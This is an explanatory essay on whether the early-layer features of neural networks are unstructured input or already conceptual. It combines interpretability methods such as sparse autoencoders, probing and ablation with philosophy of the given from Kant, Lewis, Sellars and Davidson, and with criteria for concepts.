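# Are the early-layer features of neural networks unstructured inputs or already conceptual?

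## Layers, features and the question about them

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. It does this in a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the list before it. In a network for images, some numbers in the first layer rise when a small patch of the picture contains an edge, a place where dark meets bright. In a language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, the earliest numbers correspond to single words and word fragments.

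Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a field that explains networks by their internal computations, have catalogued many such responses. It is less clear whether a first layer that responds to an edge or a word fragment has only received an input or has already classified it. On one view, the early layers hold raw material that later layers organise, much as some philosophers have thought that the senses supply a "given" which the mind then brings under concepts. On the rival view, the organising starts in the first layer, and the network contains no raw material at all. Which view is right depends partly on what counts as a concept and partly on what the layers compute.

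### What a layer computes

The simplest kind of layer is one line of algebra:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$$

Here $x$ is the input as a vector (a list of numbers), such as the brightness of each pixel in a grey-scale picture. $W$ is a matrix of weights with one row for each unit (or neuron) in the layer, and $b$ contains one further number per unit, its bias. ReLU (rectified linear unit) turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result $h$ is a vector of the layer's activations for this input, one number per unit. Training sets $W$ and $b$ by adjusting them in many small steps to improve the network's outputs.

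A hypothetical unit is connected to a patch of three by three pixels. Its weights are −1 for each pixel in the left column, 0 for the middle column and +1 for the right column, and its bias is −1. If the left column is black (0) and the right column is white (1), the weighted sum is 3 and the bias reduces it to an activation of 2. A patch of uniform grey gives 0 − 1 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The mirror image of the first patch, with white on the left, gives −3 − 1 = −4, which ReLU also turns into 0. Brightening all nine pixels by the same amount doesn't change the activation, because the right column adds as much to the sum as the left column subtracts.

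The unit performs only a few multiplications and a cut-off, but it discards the patch's overall brightness and produces the same number for many different patches. People who think of the first layer as a mere receiver will stress the simplicity of this arithmetic, while those who think of it as a classifier will stress how much information is lost.

Image networks commonly apply such a unit by convolution, which means the layer uses the same small set of weights at every position in the image. A single edge detector therefore covers the whole image, and its output is a map of where the pattern occurs. A unit's receptive field is the region of the input that can affect its activation. The made-up unit has a receptive field of nine pixels. Receptive fields grow with depth because a unit in the second layer combines several first-layer units, each with its own region.

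Language models mostly use another design, the transformer. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of "photoperiodism", which a model may receive as several tokens, perhaps including "photo". Each token has an embedding, a learned vector that represents it when it enters the model. The model looks this vector up in a table, so the token "bank" starts with the same embedding in a sentence about money as in one about rivers.

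From there on each layer adds something:

$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + f(x^{(l)})$$

The model's state as it enters layer $l$ is $x^{(l)}$, which has one vector for each position in the text, and $x^{(0)}$ is the embeddings. The function $f$ is what the layer computes with its own weights. Every layer adds its output to the vector at each position, and this running vector is called the residual stream.

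The function $f$ contains two blocks. An attention block moves information between positions. It computes how much each position should draw on the others, then adds a mixture of their contents weighted by those amounts. This is how the vector for "bank" can come to differ between the two sentences. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a function such as ReLU, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

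Each block adds its output to the stream. Barez and colleagues unroll the equation to show that the stream at any layer therefore equals the original embedding plus the sum of everything the blocks have written since (they leave aside a rescaling step that most transformers include). The embedding is still a term in the sum at the last layer, unless some block has written a vector that cancels it. In the plain layer $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b)$, the output replaces the input, so the picture of raw material that later stages work up and leave behind fits that layer better than it fits a transformer. Index 0 in the equation above is the embedding, but some studies give the number 0 to the first attention and MLP blocks, so "layer 1" can mean different places in different papers.

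### Four meanings of "feature"

Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for several kinds of things they find in a network's layers. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) lists four: a single neuron, a direction in the space of activations, an element of the "dictionary" that a sparse autoencoder learns (described below), and a node in a circuit (a small subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour).

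The single neuron came first, and it would have been the easiest to work with. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, describe the ideal case of an image classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. Real neurons often respond strongly to several things that have nothing obvious in common. One hypothesis, superposition, is that networks store more features than they have units by letting the features share units. A feature is then a direction, a particular pattern of activation across many units at once. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) writes the idea as a sum, which in slightly simplified notation is

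$$a(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,\phi_i$$

where $a(x)$ is the layer's activation vector for input $x$, each $\phi_i$ is a fixed direction, and $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present. This is a working assumption. Barez and colleagues collect counterexamples to it and treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings.

Whether to study units or directions depends on the part of the network. ReLU acts on each unit separately, which gives the individual units after it a special status. The residual stream has no comparable operation, and as Barez and colleagues explain, one could rotate its axes without changing the computation. It is therefore reasonable to study a single edge unit in an image network, but usually not a single coordinate of a token's embedding.

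From here on, a feature is a unit, or a direction in a layer's activation vector, that responds to one describable property of the input. Dictionary elements qualify because each corresponds to a direction, and circuit nodes qualify when they are units or directions. This definition is deliberately weak, so that it leaves open whether early features are conceptual. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in activation space associated with a concept, and a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts. That may suit a survey, but it makes every feature conceptual by definition, whatever we find in the early layers. Joshi and colleagues instead call any subspace a feature and leave its meaning as an empirical matter. The definition used here is slightly stricter because it also requires a response that someone can describe. Someone who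 describes a feature as responding to a "vertical edge" needs the concept of an edge, but the description doesn't show that the network has that concept.

Describing every feature in terms of the input can also mislead. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) points out that some features may concern the network's output or an intermediate step of its computation, and that a single layer may contain all three kinds. A label based on the input can therefore fit a feature fairly well and still miss what the feature is for.

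### Vehicle and content

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note another ambiguity in the word "feature", which sometimes refers to a component inside the model and sometimes to a property of the input, like a curve or positive sentiment. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) clearly uses the word in the second sense. There, a feature is an abstract property of the input, such as whether "to be or not to be" occurs in a sentence, and the pattern of activity inside the network is called a "representation".

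Philosophers of mind standardly distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal item that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. In the made-up edge unit, the vehicle is the activation, the number 2, and the content is whatever the 2 stands for, if anything. *Use and usability* (2026) uses the neutral term "internal state" for measured states that may or may not qualify as representations, and "activation" can be used in the same neutral way. "Early" describes vehicles, since they are what sits in a layer, while "edge" and "dog" name contents. A vehicle's early position in the network does not by itself settle how simple its content must be.

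Williams and colleagues ask why a state represents cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things, and the possible answers they mention include its relation to inputs, training examples, behaviour and other representations. The edge unit raises the same problem on a small scale. If a shadow falls across a white wall so that the patch is dark on the left and bright on the right, the unit's activation is 2. The unit is correct if its content is "brighter on the right than on the left", but mistaken if its content is "an object ends here". The activation alone doesn't determine which of these contents it has.

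*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) lists as one condition on representation that a state must be able to misrepresent the property it represents. It also develops the suggestion that content comes from causal role, and cites Daniel Dennett's remark that the content of an information-bearing state "must be a function of its function in the system". On this view, the content of the edge unit's 2 depends on what later layers do with it. If they use it to mark where one object stops and another begins, that is some reason to prefer the richer reading.

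### Present or used

Most of the evidence about features comes from four methods. Some show that information is present in a layer, and others show that the network uses it.

Researchers run labelled inputs through a network, record a layer's activations, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from those activations. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the labelled property is recoverable from that layer, provided that controls rule out the probe having computed the property itself. This does not show that later layers ever recover it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw a parallel with human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise.

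A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In its standard form, training minimises

$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1, \qquad z = E(h)$$

where the encoder $E$ computes how strongly each candidate feature is active, the decoder $D$ rebuilds the vector from those strengths, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large or numerous strengths in $z$. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature most and write a label for it. According to Joshi and colleagues, what this supports is that the learned set reconstructs activations sparsely and that the label predicts when the feature will be active. It does not show that the set is the only one possible, and Hu and colleagues cite work in which separately trained SAEs disagreed about individual features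 while agreeing on the subspaces these occupied. Nor does it show use.

To show that a network uses a feature, researchers have to intervene on it. In ablation, they remove a feature or component during a run, typically by setting it to zero or to its average value, and measure how the output changes. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run into another. For example, they could take the activation of a candidate dog feature from a run on a picture of a dog, insert it into a run on a picture of an empty lawn, and see whether the output moves towards "dog". Researchers can also push the residual stream along an SAE feature's direction. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the best-known case, from 2024, in which Claude, pushed along a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, would talk only about the bridge and identified itself as the bridge.

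Interventions have pitfalls too. When researchers ablate one attention component, later ones can partly compensate, so a small effect does not prove that the component normally does nothing. A large effect proves that the component matters but doesn't show what it does, a distinction Hu and colleagues describe as causal relevance versus causal role. They give an example from zebra finches, in which briefly silencing one brain region stops the bird's song at once because it also disturbs circuits downstream, whereas permanent damage to the region causes only a temporary deficit.

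The result also depends on how the information is removed. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) used a probe to find the directions that encode a linguistic property, deleted them, and checked whether BERT, an early transformer, got worse at guessing a hidden word. In one test on verbs, accuracy fell only from 56.98 to 55.60 per cent, although word class mattered much more for words such as conjunctions and determiners. Joshi and colleagues call the effect of removing part-of-speech information minimal, and take this as a sign that BERT may not use what the probe finds. But *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated this kind of test with two other removal techniques, and for one linguistic property accuracy fell from 56.98 to 44.61 and 48.20 per cent. Removing random directions with the same techniques left accuracy at about 56.6 per cent. With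 the original technique, accuracy was lower after random removal (9.24 per cent) than after targeted removal (16.96 per cent), so the drop didn't show whether the property mattered. Joshi and colleagues' general point about probes still holds, but BERT's use of parts of speech looks like a poor example of it.

### Edges, parts, objects

Textbooks usually say that the first layers of an image network detect edges, the middle layers detect parts such as eyes and wheels, and the last layers detect whole objects. This description has an experimental source in the visualisations Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus published in 2014, which showed what the units of AlexNet, a convolutional network, respond to. Barez and colleagues summarise the finding as early layers detecting edges and deeper ones responding to increasingly complex patterns. Readers can easily take this progression as an answer to the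 question about the given, with stimulus in the first layers and concepts in the last.

That reading relies on the labels more than the visualisations justify. Hu and colleagues describe how researchers found units in image networks that detected objects and other nameable things, then discovered that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of how much it matters for the task. They add that later interventions showed some of the nameable units do have a function. The ladder is a claim about what kind of thing each layer responds to, and it needs testing.

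The answer matters because people draw conclusions from a feature's label. Suppose a first-layer feature is labeled "edge" and a late one "dog", both because of the pictures that activated them highly. We can then expect each feature to activate highly on similar pictures. We can't yet conclude that the late feature stays inactive for wolves and stuffed toys, that it represents dogs rather than fur at a certain scale, or that any later part of the network uses it as a sign of a dog. Both labels rest on the same kind of evidence, so the impression that "dog" names a concept and "edge" a stimulus comes, so far, from the English words.

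## What it would mean for an input to be simply given

The obvious candidate for something given to an image network is its array of pixel values. The network doesn't compute these numbers but gets them from a camera or a file. In philosophy, however, "the given" means more than whatever arrives. It is what a mind or system allegedly receives before and independently of any conceptual organisation, and what its knowledge allegedly rests on. The word runs together three claims:

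- the causal claim, that the input comes from outside and the system's own classifying does not produce it;
- the no-structure claim, that the input has no organisation until the system imposes some;
- the epistemic claim, that the input supports knowledge without relying on any other knowledge.

A grey-scale photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image networks, consists of 50,176 numbers, say from 0 for black to 1 for white. The causal claim is true of these numbers. Light fell on a sensor, the camera recorded the numbers, and no weight in the network affected them. If someone retrained the network from scratch and loaded the same file, the input would be the same.

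The pixel values that an image network receives already have structure. They are arranged in rows and columns, so every pixel has neighbours, and they lie on a scale, so 0.7 is brighter than 0.6. Convolution relies on this grid, because connecting a unit to a three-by-three patch of pixels makes sense only if it is already settled which pixels are next to each other. Photographs also have statistical regularities that random arrays lack. A defender of the given could answer that rows and columns are not concepts, and that the given only had to be free of *conceptual* organisation. This is a fair answer, but it defends a weaker claim than that the input has no structure. The weaker claim allows the input to have plenty of form, and how much it excludes depends on what makes organisation conceptual.

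The epistemic claim fails as well, at least for a person who reads the array. Suppose the value in row 12, column 40 is 0.7. This supports the belief that something fairly bright was in front of the camera only if the reader knows from some other source that 1 stands for white (some image formats reverse the scale), that the array came from a camera rather than a random-number generator, and that the exposure was roughly normal.

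### Kant's intuitions and Lewis's abstraction

The contrast between received material and organising concepts takes its modern form from Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). Kant distinguishes intuitions, through which the senses present particular objects, from concepts, which are general representations that the understanding applies to them. He says that intuitions without concepts are blind. In *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, the media theorist Shane Denson (2025) summarises what Kant calls synthesis as a process in which the mind apprehends material in intuition, reproduces it in imagination, and recognises it under concepts.

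Kant's intuitions already have an order, although this account sounds like an early version of the edges-to-objects ladder. The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi explains in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models* (2025) that, for Kant, space and time are forms the mind contributes to whatever it senses. Denson also leaves open whether the stages of synthesis can be separated. So Kant doesn't support the claim that the inputs are unstructured. The comparison with a network is loose in any case, since a pixel array gets its spatial order from the sensor and the file format before the network processes it.

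The American pragmatist C. I. Lewis stated the two-part picture more directly in *Mind and the World Order* (1929). He distinguished the immediate data that the mind receives from the "construction or interpretation" that it brings to them (quoted in Crane 2013, *The Given*). Lewis conceded that any description of the given is an interpretation of it, but he didn't think this was a reason to deny that the given exists.

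The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis* discusses one of Lewis's examples, seeing a doorknob. Judging that it is a doorknob partly involves predicting that you would feel something hard and round if you reached out, and this prediction could be wrong. The given is what remains of the perception after you subtract everything that could conceivably be mistaken. It consists of certain felt qualities, such as the way the thing looks. In the 1929 book, Lewis says that these qualities never occur without interpretation. We separate them only in thought, as an "abstraction", for instance by noticing that an adult and a child can conceptualise the same presentation very differently.

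On Lewis's view, the given isn't an early stage of processing that ends when interpretation begins, so it would be a mistake to look for it in a particular layer. Its nearest counterpart in a network is the pixel array, which stays the same when two differently trained networks process the same photograph. But Lewis was trying to explain experience, and unlike his given, the array can exist on its own, for example as a file on a disk, without being part of anyone's experience.

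Lewis's account also treats little as given. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he did not count the similarity between a present quality and a past one as given, because any comparison relates experiences to each other and can go wrong. The made-up edge unit produces the same activation for many different patches and in that sense groups them, so even this simple feature counts as interpretation by Lewis's standard. The analogy is imperfect because Lewis had in mind a person who compares what they see with what they remember. The unit has no memory of earlier patches, although training on earlier images would have set the weights of a real unit.

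Lewis needed the given for the epistemic claim. He held that "if anything is to be probable, something must be certain", since otherwise each probable belief would rest on another probable belief without end. But he also called the given "ineffable", and it is hard to see how something nobody can state could be a premise. He later answered this with a class of statements, such as "It seems as though I am seeing a red round thing", that convey an experience without implying anything about future ones. The philosopher Nelson Goodman objected that stopping the regress doesn't require certainty, only that some beliefs have a little credibility of their own, even if later experience could overturn them.

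### Sellars's triad

The best-known attack on the given is by Wilfrid Sellars, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, which he first gave as lectures in London in 1956. His initial target is the sense-datum theory, according to which a person looking at a ripe tomato is immediately aware of a "sense content", such as a red patch, whatever is really on the table. Sellars points out that the patch is a particular thing, whereas what people know are facts, for example *that* the patch is red. The theorist therefore has to explain how sensing a thing could amount to knowing a fact. Classical sense-datum theorists, he argues, are committed to three propositions:

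A. If someone senses a red sense content, they know, without inferring it, that it is red.

B. Nobody has to acquire the ability to sense such contents.

People have to acquire the ability to know that something is a certain way (facts of the form "x is φ").

Any two of these propositions rule out the third. For example, by B, a newborn can sense a red patch without having learned anything. By A, the newborn then knows that the patch is red. But that is knowledge of the form "x is φ", and by C, the ability to have such knowledge must be acquired.

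Giving up A makes sensing a noncognitive fact, something that happens to a person but isn't knowledge. Sellars allows that sensing could still be a necessary condition of knowledge, perhaps even a logically necessary one, but it couldn't be the knowledge on which all other knowledge rests. Giving up B separates sense contents from what the theory was supposed to be about, ordinary sensations such as tickles and itches, which nobody has to learn to have. Giving up C conflicts with most empiricists' view that classification requires learning, forming concepts, and perhaps even using symbols.

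Rejecting C is a problem only for empiricists. Someone who believes in innate concepts can reject it, so the triad does not by itself refute every version of the given. Lewis took the first way out by declining to call our grasp of the given "knowledge", though he accepted that others might reasonably use the word more widely. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that if he had used it that way too, he would have had to deny C.

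Sellars also thinks people came to hold all three propositions by blending two ideas. One is that humans and animals have sensations without prior learning, and that without such sensations nobody could see that a surface is red. The other is that some inner episodes are non-inferential knowings which serve as evidence for all other empirical claims. Sensations seemed to be such knowings because it makes no sense to call a sensation false. Sellars replies that if a sensation cannot be false, it cannot be true either. Similarly, a pixel value of 0.7 cannot be false, but this does not make it certain, because a bare number is not a claim about anything.

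Sellars accepts that perception involves more than concepts. He calls the idea of sensations of red triangles "quite legitimate" and objects only to treating such sensations as knowledge. He says a baby can have one without seeing, or even seeming to see, that an object in front of it is red and triangular.

Sellars supports this by comparing three experiences: seeing that something over there is red, seeing something that merely looks red, and having it look as though there is a red object over there when there may be none. All three involve roughly the idea that a red thing is there, but they differ in how far the person endorses it. Besides the idea and the endorsement, the experiences can share a further component, which Sellars calls their descriptive content. When we talk in everyday life about how things look, we don't describe what this content is like in itself.

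Sellars thinks Descartes and Locke were mistaken to treat sensations as a kind of thought. One motive for treating them this way was that a sensation of a red triangle can occur when no red triangle exists, just as a person can believe in a divine huntress who doesn't exist. But the truth of "it is possible that the moon is made of green cheese" also doesn't depend on whether such a moon exists, and nobody thinks possibility is a kind of thought. Sellars's argument therefore leaves room for states that perception requires but that are neither concepts nor knowledge. Philosophers such as John McDowell, who hold that perceptual experience is conceptual throughout, need further arguments.

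### Scheme and content

Donald Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, attacked the broader picture in which a conceptual scheme, such as a language or a system of categories, organizes neutral content, such as experience or sensory stimuli. He called this dualism of "organizing system and something waiting to be organized" the third dogma of empiricism. W. V. Quine had earlier rejected the first two: the sharp distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, and the idea that each sentence has its own share of empirical content.

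Davidson identifies a scheme with a language, or with a set of languages that translate into each other, so two different schemes would be languages that can't be translated into each other. For both to be schemes of the same thing, there would have to be something neutral outside them. To recognise an activity as speech, we have to attribute finely distinguished beliefs and intentions to the speaker, and Davidson doubts that we could do this without translating the words. It doesn't help to imagine that Plutonian translates into Saturnian and Saturnian into English, but Plutonian not into English, because we would still have to know that the Saturnian was translating Plutonian.

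Davidson also questions the idea that a scheme "organises" content. Organising an office means arranging the books, papers and furniture in it. A scheme can organise content only if the content has parts, and content with parts is already organised to some extent. If the scheme is instead supposed to "fit" the totality of experience, he thinks this adds nothing to saying that the scheme is true.

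The translation argument doesn't obviously apply to a layer of edge units, which contains no sentences to translate. The point about organising does apply, but someone who holds the raw-material view of early layers can accept it and only has to drop the claim that the input has no structure, which was false of pixel arrays anyway. A pixel array has parts, so it makes sense to say that the first layer organises it.

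Davidson can accept the natural reply that the world acts on us and that this input doesn't depend on our concepts. In a closing passage that Denson quotes, he writes that in giving up the dualism "we do not give up the world". Objects still make our sentences true or false, and light still reaches an eye or a camera. But Davidson rejects an intermediary between us and the objects that is supposed to be neutral between all schemes and yet serve as the content they organise.

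### Does the triad apply to a network?

The propositions must be reworded to apply to networks. A becomes the claim that a network which receives a pixel array thereby knows some fact about it. B becomes the claim that the ability to receive such arrays is unacquired, which is clearly true because a network with random weights accepts the same arrays as a trained one. C becomes the claim that the ability to classify parts of the array is acquired. This is largely true of first-layer filters (the layer's shared sets of weights), because training determines them. But a random filter also responds more strongly to some patches than to others, so some selectivity exists before training, and the network acquires only a particular way of sorting patches.

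Given B and C, we must reject A. That is easy to accept here, because hardly anyone would say that loading an image is a way of knowing something. The array is a noncognitive input that the network needs for everything it does later. It is given in the causal sense, and the argument provides no reason to call it given in any other sense.

The triad leaves open whether the first layer's response is the start of something cognitive. That depends on whether anything in a network can justify anything, which people dispute because they disagree about what justification is. Reliabilists think a belief is justified when a reliable process produces it. On their view, a network that labels dogs correctly nearly every time has the right kind of process, though its outputs would also have to count as beliefs. If they do, edge activations contribute to the justification as steps in the process, without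 being reasons for anything. Someone who follows Sellars in tying knowledge to the ability to justify what one says will find no such ability in an image classifier, because a classifier can be reliable, as a thermometer is, without having reasons for its outputs.

If this second view is right, an image classifier has no given in the epistemic sense, but only because it has no knowledge that would need a foundation. That does not support the idea that its first layer is conceptual. The fact that training produced the filters does not support it either. Under C, classificatory knowledge is acquired, but it does not follow that everything acquired is classificatory knowledge. For example, training could produce a filter that merely evens out brightness.

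With language models, it is harder to say what comes from outside. Their input is text written by people who have concepts, but during a run the model receives only token IDs, which are the tokens' positions in its vocabulary. It then looks up a learned embedding for each ID, so even the first vector in the residual stream is a product of training.

### Fazi and Denson on language models

In 2025 Fazi and Denson argued over language models in Kant's and Davidson's terms. The dispute began with a 2024 essay by Fazi, in which she took the phrase "synthetic media" literally. She argued that language models perform a synthesis by combining many representations into a structured whole. In her view, they have no direct access to the things that words refer to, so they build "a world" with its own coherence, not "the world", out of word embeddings and the relations between them.

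Denson accepts the synthesis but not the separate world, which he takes to be a conceptual scheme in Davidson's sense. Showing that a model has a scheme of its own would require finding a failure of translation. Translation doesn't fail between a model's sentences and ours, and models are good at translating. Translation doesn't apply between a model's vectors and our sentences, just as it doesn't apply between a person's words and the electrical activity of their brain. Denson adds that we can recognise a model's "hallucinations" (its plausible fabrications) as errors only because we take most of its output to be about the same objects we talk about. The output is connected to those objects indirectly, through the people who wrote the training text. None of this, he says, requires us to suppose that the model believes anything.

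Fazi replies that the judgment that an output is wrong is the human reader's. In her view, an output is true for the model to the extent that it coheres with the model's own encodings, and people and models share tokens but not a view of what exists. She distinguishes a human world, a machine world, and a third that humans and machines have to construct together. She denies that this is relativism and thinks Davidson misdescribed the philosophers of science he was criticising. Thomas Kuhn, for example, came to hold that translation between theories fails only for particular groups of terms. Fazi also distances herself from the idea that a model resembles a Kantian self, since the unity she has in mind is that of a structure.

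Denson is more convincing than Fazi about errors. If an output is true for the model whenever it coheres with the model's encodings, it is hard to see how an output computed from those encodings could be false. But if a state cannot misrepresent anything, there is little reason to say that it represents, and Fazi's account depends on representation throughout. She could stop describing outputs as true and keep the claim that models organise text in ways of their own, which is quite plausible and doesn't require a separate world.

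The exchange settles less about early layers than its vocabulary suggests. Fazi denies that there is any unmediated access to reality, but that is compatible with the causal claim, because a token's number comes from outside the model however the model then represents it. Denson's case rests on finished sentences and how we interpret them, but a model could write true sentences about the sea even if the vector for "sea" that enters its first layer were not yet about anything.

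## What it takes for a representation to be conceptual

People use the word "concept" for abilities that differ a great deal in difficulty. Some researchers credit an animal with a concept once it can tell one kind of thing from another, while some philosophers reserve the word for creatures that can give reasons. Four criteria cover most of this range, roughly in order of how much they demand:

- selectivity: the representation responds to one property and not to others;
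- invariance: it keeps doing so when the property comes with different appearances;
- recombination: the system can combine it with other representations to represent new states of affairs;
- inferential role: it can serve as a premise or a conclusion in reasoning.

These are easier to understand through simple cases than in a network with millions of weights. The cases here are a thermostat, a machine that sorts tomatoes by colour, and a person who looks at a tomato and judges that it is red.

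### Telling things apart

In an old-fashioned thermostat, a strip of two metals bends as it cools, because one metal shrinks more than the other. At a set temperature, the strip closes a switch that turns on the heating. Humidity, noise and the time of day don't affect the strip, so it is quite selective. But it responds to its own temperature rather than the room's, so a lamp under it will keep the heating off in a freezing room.

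Every real detector has some weakness like this, so selectivity needs a more careful definition than "responds only to X". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) separates sensitivity (the feature is active when X is present) from specificity (it reaches its strongest activations only when X is present). Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who thought of concepts as words in an inner language, had a more ambitious proposal. On a dark night, a horse might make someone think "cow". According to *Jerry Fodor on non-conceptual content* (Balog, 2009), Fodor held that the thought is still about cows, because horses can cause it only because cows can, and cows' ability to cause it doesn't depend on anything else in that way. In the thermostat, the room's temperature moves the switch only because the strip's temperature does, so on this view the switch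 would at best be about the strip.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* considers the view that having a concept of something just means being able to discriminate it from its surroundings or act on it suitably. On that view, selectivity is enough for a concept, and any evidence that infants and animals represent the world is also evidence that they have concepts. But a thermostat, if it represents anything, would then also have a concept of cold, which is the usual reason for wanting a stronger criterion.

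The sorting machine shows what invariance adds. Suppose it measures how much red and green light a tomato reflects, and keeps the tomato if the ratio of red to green is above 1. A ripe tomato gives readings of 120 and 60, a ratio of 2, and an unripe one gives 80 and 100, a ratio of 0.8. Halving the light halves all four readings but doesn't change the ratios, so the machine still sorts correctly in dim light. But under a reddish bulb that raises every red reading by half, the unripe tomato gives 120 and 100, a ratio of 1.2, and the machine keeps it. An engineer could fix this by placing a white tile in view and dividing each tomato's ratio by the tile's. The tile's ratio is 1 in ordinary light and 1.5 under the reddish bulb, so the unripe tomato's corrected ratio is 0.8 in both.

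With the tile, the machine is both selective and, within limits, invariant. The thermostat is invariant only in a trivial sense, because it receives a single quantity and has no varied appearances to allow for. The person handles more variation than either, and can recognise red on a matt wall, a wet tomato and a shiny car.

Even so, few philosophers would say the improved machine has the concept of red. English speakers hear a sharp difference between "r" and "l", whoever is speaking, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that they can do this without any representation of the sound that they could use in deliberate thinking. It treats the representations they use to hear the difference as categorical but not conceptual. Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels also require more than the ability to group similar stimuli, as when an animal recognises birds by their beaks.

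### Putting representations together

The best-known version of the third criterion is the Generality Constraint, from Gareth Evans's *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Evans held that a person who thinks that an object is F uses two separable abilities. One is the ability to think of the object, which they could also use to think that it is G. The other is a grasp of what it is to be F, which they could also use to think about other objects. So anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can also think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. The person looking at the tomato meets this constraint. If they can think that the tomato is red and the lime is green, they can also think that the lime is red, although they have probably never seen a red lime.

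Evans, Christopher Peacocke and Richard Heck treat the constraint as necessary for conceptual thought. Fodor expects a similar ability, since a system that can form the sentence "the dog chases the cat" in an inner language should also be able to form "the cat chases the dog". If the constraint is necessary, some impressive abilities don't count as conceptual thought. For example, infants look longer when a rotating screen seems to pass through an object hidden behind it, as if they had expected the object to stop it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the representations behind this expectation are not conceptual if they serve only to track objects and the infant can't use them to think about anything else.

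It is less clear whether recombination is also sufficient. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, discusses an example from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp. A dog treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and always treats a third dog as a threat. The first dog seems to represent the individuals separately from the ways they can be. Camp uses "minimalism" for the view that any abilities that recombine systematically like this are conceptual. She thinks this view is too weak and that concepts must also be stimulus-independent, meaning that the creature can represent things it isn't currently confronting.

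This extra condition matters for the sorting machine. If the engineer adds a scale, the machine can sort tomatoes into four bins: red and heavy, red and light, green and heavy, green and light. Each colour reading combines with each weight, so the machine arguably has some concepts under minimalism. Newen and Bartels likewise hold that a concept of one colour requires a concept of a contrasting colour and two contrasting concepts of another sort, such as shape, and the four bins fit this pattern. But they also require the ability to recognise an object again, and representations that don't depend on the stimulus. When the belt is empty, the machine has no colour reading, so it can't represent that yesterday's crate was red or that the next one might be.

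### Giving and taking reasons

Sellars and his follower Robert Brandom hold that having a concept requires being able to reason with it. Brandom compares a parrot trained to squawk "That's red!" at red things with a person who makes the same report. The parrot may be just as reliable, but the person knows what follows from the report (the thing is coloured, and it isn't green all over) and what would count against it. Sellars likewise thought that having the concept of a colour requires knowing something about the conditions in which we can tell a thing's colour by looking. The person who judges the tomato to be red can conclude that it is ripe, and can take the judgment back on noticing that the kitchen lamp is orange. The thermostat's switch only turns on the boiler. The sorting machine corrects for the lamp, but the correction is a fixed step in its arithmetic, and the result only moves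 a flap.

Beckmann and Queloz give the standard example from this tradition, that nobody grasps "bachelor" without grasping its connections to "man" and "unmarried". Fodor rejects the general claim. As Balog explains, Fodor thinks a creature could have the concept of a cow without having any other concept, such as that of an animal or milk. On his account, concepts have causal roles, but those roles don't determine which concept each one is. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science draws a related distinction between a concept, which is the representation that refers to cows, and a "conception", which is the information about cows that the thinker stores with it and uses in inference.

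When we test a particular feature in a network, this disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Fodor also thinks that thoughts enter into computations that respect their logical form, so a state that took part in no reasoning would have a poor claim to be a concept on his view too. But he denies that any specific inference is required for having a concept. McDowell goes further than Sellars's basic point in the other direction, and ties having a concept to being able to justify certain judgments in words. That would exclude animals and infants by definition. One can reply that the judgments need only be justified, whether or not the creature can defend them, or that someone can identify a reason without communicating it.

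### Representing without concepts

An early feature that fails most of these criteria could still be more than raw material, because it could have nonconceptual content. A state has nonconceptual content if it represents the world as being a certain way even though whoever is in the state need not have the concepts we would use to describe it. The idea contrasts with a rule about ordinary beliefs that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the conceptual constraint, which says that a description of what someone thinks should use only concepts that the thinker has. If you believe your car is in the driveway, it would be wrong to describe your belief in terms of particle physics, even though particles make up the car, because that isn't how you think about it. Defenders of nonconceptual content agree that a description should respect how the subject takes the world to be, but they deny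 that only concepts determine this.

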